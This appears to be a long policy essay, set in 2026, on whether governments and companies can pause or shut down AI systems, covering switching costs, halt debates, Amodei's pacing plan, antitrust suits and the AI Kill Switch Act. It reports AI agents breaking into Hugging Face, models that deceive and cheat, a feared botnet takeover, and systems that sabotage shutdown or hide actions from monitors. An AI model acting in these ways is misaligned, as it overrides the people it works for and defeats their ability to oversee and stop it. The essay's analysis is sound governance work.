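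Jan Kulveit replied, in what he called a "very rough response", that holding an office doesn't guarantee real power. Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how much it collects or how the government spends it. An AI system that faithfully serves an institution might likewise favour the institution's interests over those of the person nominally in charge. One of his co-authors added that leaders might knowingly accept a long period of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards, and that each such bargain would pressure others to make one. A different commenter objected to the royal example because English and French kings lost much of their power through revolts and executions, which nobody could have overlooked.

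Davidson suggests that people could respond as problems emerge, but this addresses only half of Collingridge's dilemma. A slow change gives people time to learn about the harm, but it also gives dependence time to grow. Whether waiting is wise depends on which happens faster, and neither side has measured that. If Davidson is right about who ends up with power, a small group could still switch the systems off, but its members would also own them and would lose the most by doing so.

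Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind leave out organised opposition. In them, each loss of human influence leads to another without resistance, whereas people have often resisted technologies or changed how they used them. Personal attachment can deepen dependence, as when users protested at OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o, but people also react against what they feel others are forcing on them. Jedlička thinks merely expecting very advanced AI could set off major conflict. Opposition that began so early might stop a system while doing so would cause little disruption, but opponents would have to act before they had clear evidence of harm.

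### Replacing one model and stopping them all

Many customers can change models easily. According to Observer's column, several models do most business tasks equally well, so customers choose the cheaper one. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites an analyst's finding that Chinese open models have more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many models. These platforms probably attract customers who like to switch, so a bank or a hospital may move more slowly. Even on Vercel, Anthropic kept nearly two-thirds of the spending, which may mean that customers moved their simpler, cheaper tasks first.

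When customers can easily switch to another model, a government or a customer can remove a single model with less disruption. But much of the loss from a shutdown then falls on the developer, which has more reason to resist because some of the customers who leave won't return.

Mondaq advises firms to plan for a shutdown by arranging a second AI provider, older technology or manual workarounds. A second AI provider protects a firm if the first has problems, but not if all advanced models share a flaw or have to stop at once. The more reliable the second provider is, the harder it is for a manager to justify paying for people who can do the work by hand. Being able to easily switch providers can therefore make firms more dependent on AI overall, even as it makes them less dependent on each AI company.

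Governments may follow the same pattern. MacCarthy argues that the June order will make it harder for the United States to persuade other countries to give up Chinese models, since American ones might suddenly become unavailable. A country that keeps both is less vulnerable to losing either one, but it has no protection if both have to stop.

A halt that covered only the newest models would disrupt customers much less than one that covered all AI. Mondaq notes that older models often do a job just as well. Observer's columnist, who works with large businesses, finds that many still use AI for basic tasks that older models can handle, and have only a handful of agents and little infrastructure for more important work. Such firms could probably manage without the latest models in 2026. Their suppliers would find it harder, because the newest models bring in most of the money.

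## The case for keeping systems running to stay ahead

Some of the people who would have to order a halt think it would be a mistake, and several of them publicly explained why in September 2026. The researcher Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX backed him.

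Most of the replies were about developing new models, but they are also relevant to models already in use. A government that won't delay the next model for fear of falling behind China has a similar reason not to withdraw the current one.

Opponents of a halt make three arguments. Some think the danger is overstated. Others grant the danger but think a rival's lead would be worse. Others want a lead now so that their country can slow down later without falling behind. If China provably stopped, those who think the danger is overstated would carry on because they see no reason to stop, while those who mainly fear a Chinese lead could stop too. Those who want a lead for safety's sake plan to slow down eventually even if China doesn't.

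### Doubts about the danger

On 14 September, President Donald Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference. Over the speakerphone, Trump called the alarm about AI "a hoax". He acknowledged that the government had to act prudently, "but that doesn't mean we're going to stop an industry" (Raj, 2026, *I'm telling you, it's a hoax*).

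Trump mainly questioned the motives behind the alarm over AI, which he thought suited his political opponents and China. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he asked when the leaders of any industry had ever sought regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He also argued that data centres make states wealthy. These arguments don't address how dangerous the systems are. Trump doesn't object to every stop, since he took credit for stopping AI companies from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and his administration had issued the June order against Anthropic's models.

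Huang called predictions of catastrophe "not grounded in science" and said that the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety. He has a point about the numbers, since Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement and AI-risk specialists' estimates tend to run high. But without a scientific forecast, the risk is unknown and could still be large. Huang also has a lot of money at stake. Nvidia's shares fell 3.4% that day as investors worried about a slowdown in spending, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*.

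David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, took a milder view. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said the mood was "becoming a panic", partly because of the coming elections. He thinks companies can manage the risks and wants them to "proceed safely". *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed OpenAI's management for the July break-in at Hugging Face. If bad management caused the incident, better management might prevent the next one without a halt. But the managers he blamed were running one of the world's leading AI companies, so it isn't obvious who would do better.

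### Leaving worried companies to stop by themselves

Sacks also addressed companies that are frightened by their own models, telling CBS News, "If you can't control it, then don't do it." In a post on 13 September he offered his support to any company that slowed down for this reason, but told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Bessent agreed that companies "can slow down any time they want to", as did Huang and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives.

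Sacks suspected the companies of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry's leaders shape the rules to keep newer competitors out. Amodei had asked for an exemption from antitrust law so that rivals could discuss safety. This felt like haggling to Sacks, who thought companies had a basic duty to make their products safe and shouldn't demand legal favours for doing so. He would accept narrow standards for transparency and auditing if the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg interview. Sacks has his own interests in the industry, as his past investments include SpaceX, which develops the Grok models.

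Sacks expects regulation to protect the leading companies, while Trump said that strong regulation would bankrupt them. Either might be true of a particular rule. A company can also benefit from a rule that makes people safer.

Sacks is right that a company needs nobody's permission to switch off its own system, but its rivals may keep theirs running. He expects a company to stop without waiting for them. Yet he treats the same problem as a reason for a country to carry on, saying that if the United States paused, the Chinese "will race ahead".

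Liability might justify the difference. Bessent told Congress that the best safeguard is to hold developers responsible for what they build, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. In the invented example of two operators, each system earns its operator 3 a year and imposes an expected loss of 2 on each operator. An operator ignores the 2 that its rival bears. If a court made it pay for that loss too, its expected cost would be 4, more than it earns, and it would switch its system off regardless of what its rival did. No court can enforce such payments between the United States and China.

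Liability works least well for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. Bessent accused the companies of asking for a liability waiver along with their slowdown. Amodei's request was about antitrust law, although OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm caused by AI.

### Fear of a Chinese lead

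Johnson told reporters that there can be no moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). This is his main argument, and it doesn't depend on whether AI is dangerous. Two days earlier, he had warned on CNN that "China will overlap us" (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026).

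Bessent described even higher stakes on 8 September, four days before Amodei's essay. He said that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter", and that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" (Bloomberg, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*).

Proponents of the best version of this argument accept that AI might cause a disaster. They argue that if only the Americans stop, they exchange a risk they partly control for one they don't, and give up military capability that might have helped them cope with it.

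How much risk this justifies depends on how bad a Chinese lead would be, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity (e) in their race model. Suppose the United States would certainly win if it kept its systems running, and China would win with a perfectly safe system if the United States switched them off. The United States then does better by keeping them running as long as its own chance of causing a disaster is below e. It should accept any risk under 50% if e is 0.5, and any risk short of certainty if e is 1.

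Taken literally, Bessent's remark implies that e is close to 1. He offered little evidence for a value that high, and James Fearon's point about nuclear deterrence suggests a lower one. The value matters because an official who shares Bessent's view of the stakes has almost no reason to switch off a dangerous system while China's systems keep running.

### Britain and the European Union

The British government, which has no lead in AI to protect, rejected a kill switch for other reasons. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, had proposed a legal power to order an emergency shutdown of an AI system. The government answered on 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay. LBC's *UK Government rejects calls for ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", and reports the argument that blocking models at home wouldn't prevent people from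 developing or misusing them elsewhere. The government also said that companies were responsible for the safety of their products and that any new measures should be proportionate.

Unlike Trump, ministers accepted that the danger was real, but they argued that Britain couldn't remove it alone. That is a good objection to a permanent ban, but Clement-Jones wanted a power for emergencies. Shutting down a malfunctioning system in a British data centre could limit the damage in Britain even if other copies kept running abroad.

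Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds said Britain might lose access to the best models if it forced regulation on their developers. Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* quotes him warning against countries designing rules "when they've got no one to regulate". Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites a finding that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the United Kingdom compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. She blames regulation, but Britain had no dedicated AI safety law, so it's unclear how much regulation can explain the British figure.

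The government's position also shifted in October, when it proposed powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse. Reynolds's fear about access applies to these powers too.

Germany's digital ministry rejected a halt to AI development two days after Amodei's essay. PYMNTS's *Germany Says Europe Can’t Afford to Slow AI Development* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who did not consider it "a viable option for Europe", because Europe needs more AI of its own to become less dependent on others. Even a halt that everyone observed would leave Europe behind the United States. The ministry still took the warnings seriously and wanted international oversight that included the United States and China.

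Other European leaders were more sympathetic. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, compared some of the proposals to nuclear non-proliferation agreements and criticised Trump for dismissing the warnings (Heine, *L'Europe entre dans le débat sur la sécurité de l'IA*). On 16 September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen sided with the companies and promised to invite them to discuss how Europe could support a slower pace (Reuters, *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks*, 2026).

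### A lead to spend on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an AI investment fund, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead in AI is a means to safety. He thinks superintelligence could be very dangerous and expects it to arrive quickly once AI systems can do AI research themselves.

Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty could control this competition. By the time both governments took AI seriously enough to sign one, they would also see that a few months' delay might leave them behind for good. Each would be tempted to restart its work in secret and would fear that the other already had.

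Aschenbrenner thinks a halt to AI would be unstable, because a small violation could bring a decisive advantage. He compares it to an agreement to have no nuclear weapons at all, under which the first country to rebuild a few could threaten everyone else. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union could cut their arsenals safely in the 1980s because both kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating.

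He therefore wants the United States and its allies to build a healthy lead and "cash in" part of it at the most dangerous moment. If they were two years ahead, they could spend some months making their systems safe and still be ahead, but a two-month lead would leave them no margin. He also wants AI companies to guard their models' weights far more closely, because a rival that stole them would erase the lead at once.

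In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a bigger lead also increases safety, but only because the leader knows the size of its lead and wants to avoid a disaster. To use its lead this way, a real government has to recognise the dangerous moment and be willing to slow down.

No leading government had announced such a slowdown by early December 2026. In September, after a summit with Xi Jinping at which the two countries agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The June order against Anthropic took leading American models out of service, but it didn't halt research.

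Companies have sometimes held back a model. LBC cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5.1 only to vetted American organisations. A developer that restricts a model this way loses some sales but can still use the model for its own research, so it loses little of its technical lead. Amodei's proposal would have gone further, and Trump rejected it.

### How far ahead the United States is

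After the summit, Trump said the American lead in AI was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and added that some people say two years, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He didn't explain the basis for his estimate.

Published comparisons suggest a smaller gap between American and Chinese models. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the performance difference between the best models from each country at 2.7%, and found that the two countries had traded the lead on various benchmarks since early 2025. These figures appear in *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), which the Russian state outlet Sputnik reprinted from a Chinese state newspaper. A difference in scores doesn't directly show how far behind a country is in time, because the last few points on a test may take a week or a year to gain.

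Early in 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Such comparisons leave out models that developers have not released, so the true American lead may be longer.

The United States is much further ahead in computing. In November, Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. Comparing two sites doesn't measure the gap between the countries, but the estimate fits Bessent's statement that the United States has a "substantial lead" in advanced chips. With fewer chips, China would probably find it harder to use an American pause to get ahead.

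A country with a large lead can stop briefly and still be ahead. Suppose every American developer stopped work for three months while China continued at full speed and closed the gap by three months. The United States would still be nine months ahead on Trump's lowest estimate and four months ahead on Epoch AI's average. The lead would nearly disappear only at the narrowest gap Epoch AI found. Withdrawing a deployed model would usually reduce the lead by less, because the developer could continue its research, though it would lose revenue.

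Bessent complained to Congress that Chinese developers "distill" American models, meaning that they train their own models on the American models' answers. He called "distill" a polite word for stealing. To the extent that he is right, Chinese progress would slow without access to new American models.

Aschenbrenner would reply that if AI systems greatly speed up research, a rival could cover in three months what used to take a year, so a country that could stop without losing its lead in 2026 might not be able to do so later. A stop can also last longer than planned. These are good reasons to keep a stop short and not to leave it too late, but they don't show that a brief one would be ruinous for a country that is a year ahead.

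### When both sides reason this way

Chinese officials can make every one of these arguments about the United States. If both governments decide they must stay ahead, both will keep their systems running, and each will confirm the other's fears. Some Chinese commentators already see the American debate this way. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, described the Sputnik article's call for a slowdown as a way to hold China back, and predicted that no company would actually slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

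Bessent answers that the two sides aren't alike. "It does matter whether the good guys or the bad guys have this," he told Congress, as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. This is a serious answer to worries about how people will use AI. A government that uses it to watch its citizens or threaten its neighbours does harm that another government might not. But it doesn't address loss of control, since an AI system that ignores its operators won't follow their values, good or bad. And a Chinese official who believes China is the better guardian of the technology will keep going too.

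Sacks says of the Chinese, "It's pretty clear they're not going to stop." If this prediction is right, American restraint wouldn't bring about a joint halt. But the Chinese could cite Trump's promise not to slow down and predict the same of the United States. Each side's refusal to stop therefore doesn't show whether it would stop if it expected a joint halt to last.

Aschenbrenner's argument answers the objection better because it starts from the fact that both sides think alike. He expects each side to break an agreement for fear that the other will, so he relies on a lead for safety. But a rival that believes falling behind is permanent will race harder, or try to steal or sabotage the leader's work. The United States would then have to put more effort into staying ahead, and might never feel secure enough to use its lead for safety.

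## The case for an agreed halt between rivals

Two rivals that keep their AI systems running for fear of each other may both gain by agreeing to stop. In the invented example of two operators, stopping together raises each one's payoff from −1 to 0 a year, but either could then get 1 by restarting in secret. Supporters of an agreed halt therefore want promises that bind each side only while the other keeps its word, and that carry a penalty if broken. In the example, a fine of more than 1 a year would deter cheating if the other side always detected it. If the other side detected only half of all cheating, the fine would have to exceed 2.

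AI companies already make conditional promises. For example, OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them, according to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026). An agreed halt would need the reverse, with each company holding back on condition that its rivals did too.

### How Amodei changed his mind

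In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Dario Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the method for building powerful AI is so simple that if one company declined to build it, others would do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, he expected authoritarian countries to keep going, and he saw no way to enforce a promise to stop. He wanted to deny those countries advanced chips and use the resulting lead to build more carefully, which is close to Aschenbrenner's plan.

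By the summer, Amodei was more worried about the speed of AI than about the difficulty of slowing it. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In June, the Anthropic Institute, part of his company, published a post about slowing or pausing AI development.

In July, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed an open letter about pacing AI development. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, which is hostile to the letter, lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. The signatories acknowledged an "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work, according to Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They asked the US government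 to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development (using AI to build better AI).

In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, read the letter as a case for building the option to slow down later. They want the government to start with measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. Dossier objects that nobody could check whether China was complying, so an agreement would slow only the United States. That is a reason to doubt any agreement signed before the tools to check compliance exist, but the letter asked for those tools and did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

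In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for the slowdown itself. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned group of agents could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the internet.

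Earlier calls for a pause had put Amodei off because he didn't see what anyone would do with the extra time, but he now had an answer. The models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study how these faults arise. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reason to keep existing models available to researchers, but that work doesn't require selling them to customers in the meantime.

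### Three steps, and where they stop

The first step in Amodei's plan is for each frontier company to give outside evaluators permanent access to its systems, much like an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.

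In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes how this might work. A model that showed a certain ability, such as breaking into software without human help, would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer could develop it further. Companies could also limit the computing power they use for training, or their use of AI to improve AI.

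The third step is to bring in authoritarian governments, above all China's. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of ambition for this step, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei likens to the American and Soviet agreements that capped nuclear missiles, though it would be much harder to verify. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he considers a global pause unlikely.

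Amodei states that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Pacing would also leave deployed systems running, as Rodriguez notes of slowdowns in general. The plan affects how easily AI can be switched off mainly through its first step, because evaluators inside a company might discover that a running system was dangerous and tell people outside. Slower releases would give evaluators more time to find faults before customers came to depend on a model, but customers would also use each model for longer and build more around it.

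### What his rivals agreed to

Sam Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development, and promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators on the same terms, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" but made no commitment. Neither man endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

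A broader group made more formal commitments on 29 September, when the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of oversight: controls on each model, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding.

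None of those four layers limits how fast a company may go or specifies when it must withdraw a model. In the text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the signatories hold every company responsible for developing "its own technology safely", so one company's duties don't depend on what the others do. This makes the accord easy to sign, but it doesn't reassure a company that fears losing customers if it slows down.

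Even the commitment to evaluators may be weaker in practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes what Anthropic and OpenAI have done but says neither has given evaluators the full access an employee would have, because both have trade secrets to protect. A rival deciding whether to trust a promise would want to know what the evaluators can't see.

In November Anthropic slowed down slightly on its own. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. It also adopted a waiting period. If a newly trained model advances the frontier, Anthropic waits 14 days before using it for research on future models, except for safety work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to require every company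 to wait 60 to 90 days. He called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November.

### Would Amodei stop if everyone did?

In the November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He now supports a substantial slowdown, which he had ruled out in January, but he still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable".

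He gives three reasons against a stop: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed the last of these.

An agreement that China kept would address only the first reason. Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if it included everyone who matters, and suspects he wouldn't. If Mowshowitz is right, better verification might persuade Amodei to accept a slower pace but not a full stop.

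Amodei's promise to stop if AI proved unsafe isn't conditional on what rivals do, which makes it stronger than most such promises. But it depends on Anthropic recognising the danger, and Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would do so.

### A treaty and a bill

In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would create a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict the scale of AI training. Members would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. They would also ban research that led towards superintelligence or made compliance harder to verify.

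The draft would stop more capable models from being built but leave most deployed systems alone, preserving access to current applications that are safe. Members would know where large numbers of chips were, which might help them locate a running system that later proved dangerous. Someone would still have to decide to switch it off and accept the loss.

Few countries would need to agree to a halt for it to cover most of the world's AI computing. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share at roughly 75%, the Chinese share at 15% and the European Union's at about 5%. An agreement between the United States and China could therefore cover about 90%, if both governments could enforce it on their own territory.

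Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill in 2026 that combines a ban with a temporary pause. Under a national law, domestic companies don't have to trust one another to comply, because the government can punish any that don't. The law can't give them the same assurance about a company in China.

### Competition law

American companies that agreed to halt together might be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that courts weigh the benefits of some agreements between competitors against the harms, but treat others as illegal whatever their effects. An agreement whose only purpose is to restrict output is the second kind, and a safety justification would be unlikely to make it legal. Agreeing to withdraw products already on sale would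 probably be legally riskier than agreeing to slow research, because the cut in output would be obvious.

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. They relied on the executives' public statements, as Stan (2026) describes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need an antitrust waiver, which the subscribers treat as evidence that the companies knew the risk. They cite Altman's later statement that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption as evidence of intent.

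The subscribers don't dispute that AI is dangerous, and they accept that a company may slow down by itself. But they argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. On this view, the law allows a company to halt alone, which companies are afraid to do, but forbids them from agreeing to halt if their rivals do too, which they might accept. That protects customers if companies can be relied on to stop a dangerous system alone, but otherwise it protects competition and makes customers less safe.

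Companies can take some steps without agreeing to restrict output. Holland & Knight note that embedded evaluators require no coordination between competitors, and that a court would view companies more favorably if they funded safety research together but set their own timetables. But an agreed halt is meant to assure companies about one another's speed, and these steps would not do that. Existing legal exemptions offer only partial protection.

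The government could solve the problem by ordering companies to slow down, since they would then be obeying a rule rather than making a private agreement. Amodei prefers this route because regulation also covers companies that refuse to cooperate. He also wants voluntary standards because passing laws takes time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Until those laws pass, the companies most willing to cooperate are also the most exposed to lawsuits.

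### Freezing the order

Other critics share Sacks's suspicion that the leading companies want rules that keep newer competitors out. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that new companies couldn't afford to comply with heavy regulation. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, made much the same argument in November. He added that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but had no plan for aligning the officials who would control its kill switch.

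Whether a slowdown protects the leading companies depends on which companies it restrains. If it restrains only the leaders, the others can catch up. Amodei notes in his January essay that two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. But a small company might cross that threshold just as it became a serious competitor, and a limit on computing power could stop it from ever overtaking companies that had trained their best models before the limit took effect.

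The American Conservative also questions the evaluators' independence, citing family and funding links between Anthropic's leadership and METR, the evaluation group that investigated the Hugging Face incident. It reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The links don't show that anyone has given a false report, but they matter more in an agreement between rivals than in an ordinary audit, because each company would be giving up business based on what somebody else's evaluators told it.

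### The Chinese reading

In his essay, Amodei asked China to cooperate and the United States to hold China back. He warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world, and wanted to keep the restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

Chinese officials and state media criticized the second half. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the CEO's warnings fearmongering, and that the state-run Global Times described the essay as a "Cold War playbook" meant to contain China. China Daily, also state-run, compared the plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

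The reading fits the text, though state media have their own reasons to offer it. Lizzi Lee, a China specialist at the Asia Society Policy Institute, asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing. The New Indian Express columnist counts three paragraphs on chips in the essay and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. The columnist also cites a formal model in which a country that is behind stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips.

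Chinese leaders have their own fears about AI. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote the day after Amodei's essay that foreign AI could find weaknesses in China's critical infrastructure and carry out complex attacks. He was mainly worried about hostile people using AI, whereas Amodei's plan is largely about systems that escape control. An agreement on misuse might therefore be easier to reach than one on the pace of development. The Korea Times cites a modest precedent, a November 2024 agreement between the US and Chinese governments that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons.

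The United States might also be able to slow down before China agrees to anything. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait longer to copy it, so the gap might hardly change. The delay would leave time to negotiate. But the most obvious thing to offer China in return for a verified halt is access to chips, and Amodei still wants to keep export controls in place.

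## The case for forcing a shutdown by law or by threat

An agreed halt works only if everyone who can switch off a system agrees to do so. Some legislators would rather let officials order a company to switch off a dangerous system, whether or not the company agrees. A government cannot give such an order to a foreign army or to a company that operates entirely abroad, but it can threaten to sabotage their data centres. Some strategists expect such threats to restrain the great powers.

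### What an order changes

If a law made every company in a country switch off the same kind of system on the same day, no company would lose customers to a domestic rival. The companies might prefer this to keeping their systems running, as the two operators in the invented example would.

Most of the American proposals of 2026 were narrower and would let an official stop one company's system after something went wrong, while its competitors' systems kept running. That company would still lose customers, so it would have a motive not to report incidents. But every company would have to maintain a working off switch, so none could gain an advantage by neglecting it.

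The United States can regulate any company that sells AI to Americans, including a Chinese one. It can't make that company stop serving customers in China, or make the Chinese army stop using its systems. A domestic shutdown order therefore doesn't reassure an official who, like Speaker Mike Johnson, mainly fears that America will lose its lead over China.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The bill would cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others, for example as a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

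The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules requiring these companies to stay able to suspend an account, cut off all users, stop a model from answering requests or shut it down. The department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. If the final rules required backups, companies would have to keep some of the fallbacks that competition otherwise leads them to drop.

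The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but only after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. An incident qualifies if an AI system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million of damage. It also qualifies if the system sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its actions from monitoring, or pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Officials could therefore act before anyone was hurt, but they could not act on a forecast alone.

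The company would carry out the order itself. The government would have no shutdown button and no direct access to the company's servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, so the model could be restarted later. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and if the Secretary did not answer in five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

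A company that broke the bill's rules would face a fine of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day if it defied an emergency order. Even the higher fine is small for the largest developers, equal to about 11% of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If obeying an order cost Anthropic more than $20 million a day, it would lose less money by paying the fine. For a company that only just met the bill's revenue threshold, about $1.4 million a day, the same fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue.

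DW observes that even if the bill passed, it would still rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. The fines support that view, since a company could treat them as an ordinary business expense. But the government could also inspect a company's premises to check that a system was off, and the Attorney General could sue. A judge could then order the company to comply, and executives could hardly treat defying a court the same way as paying a fine.

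The reporting rule looks weaker. A company would have 15 days to tell the government about an incident, which is a long time in an emergency. Staying silent would cost it at most $2 million a day, while a report might lead to an order that cost it far more. The Secretary can't order a shutdown over an incident that only the company knows about.

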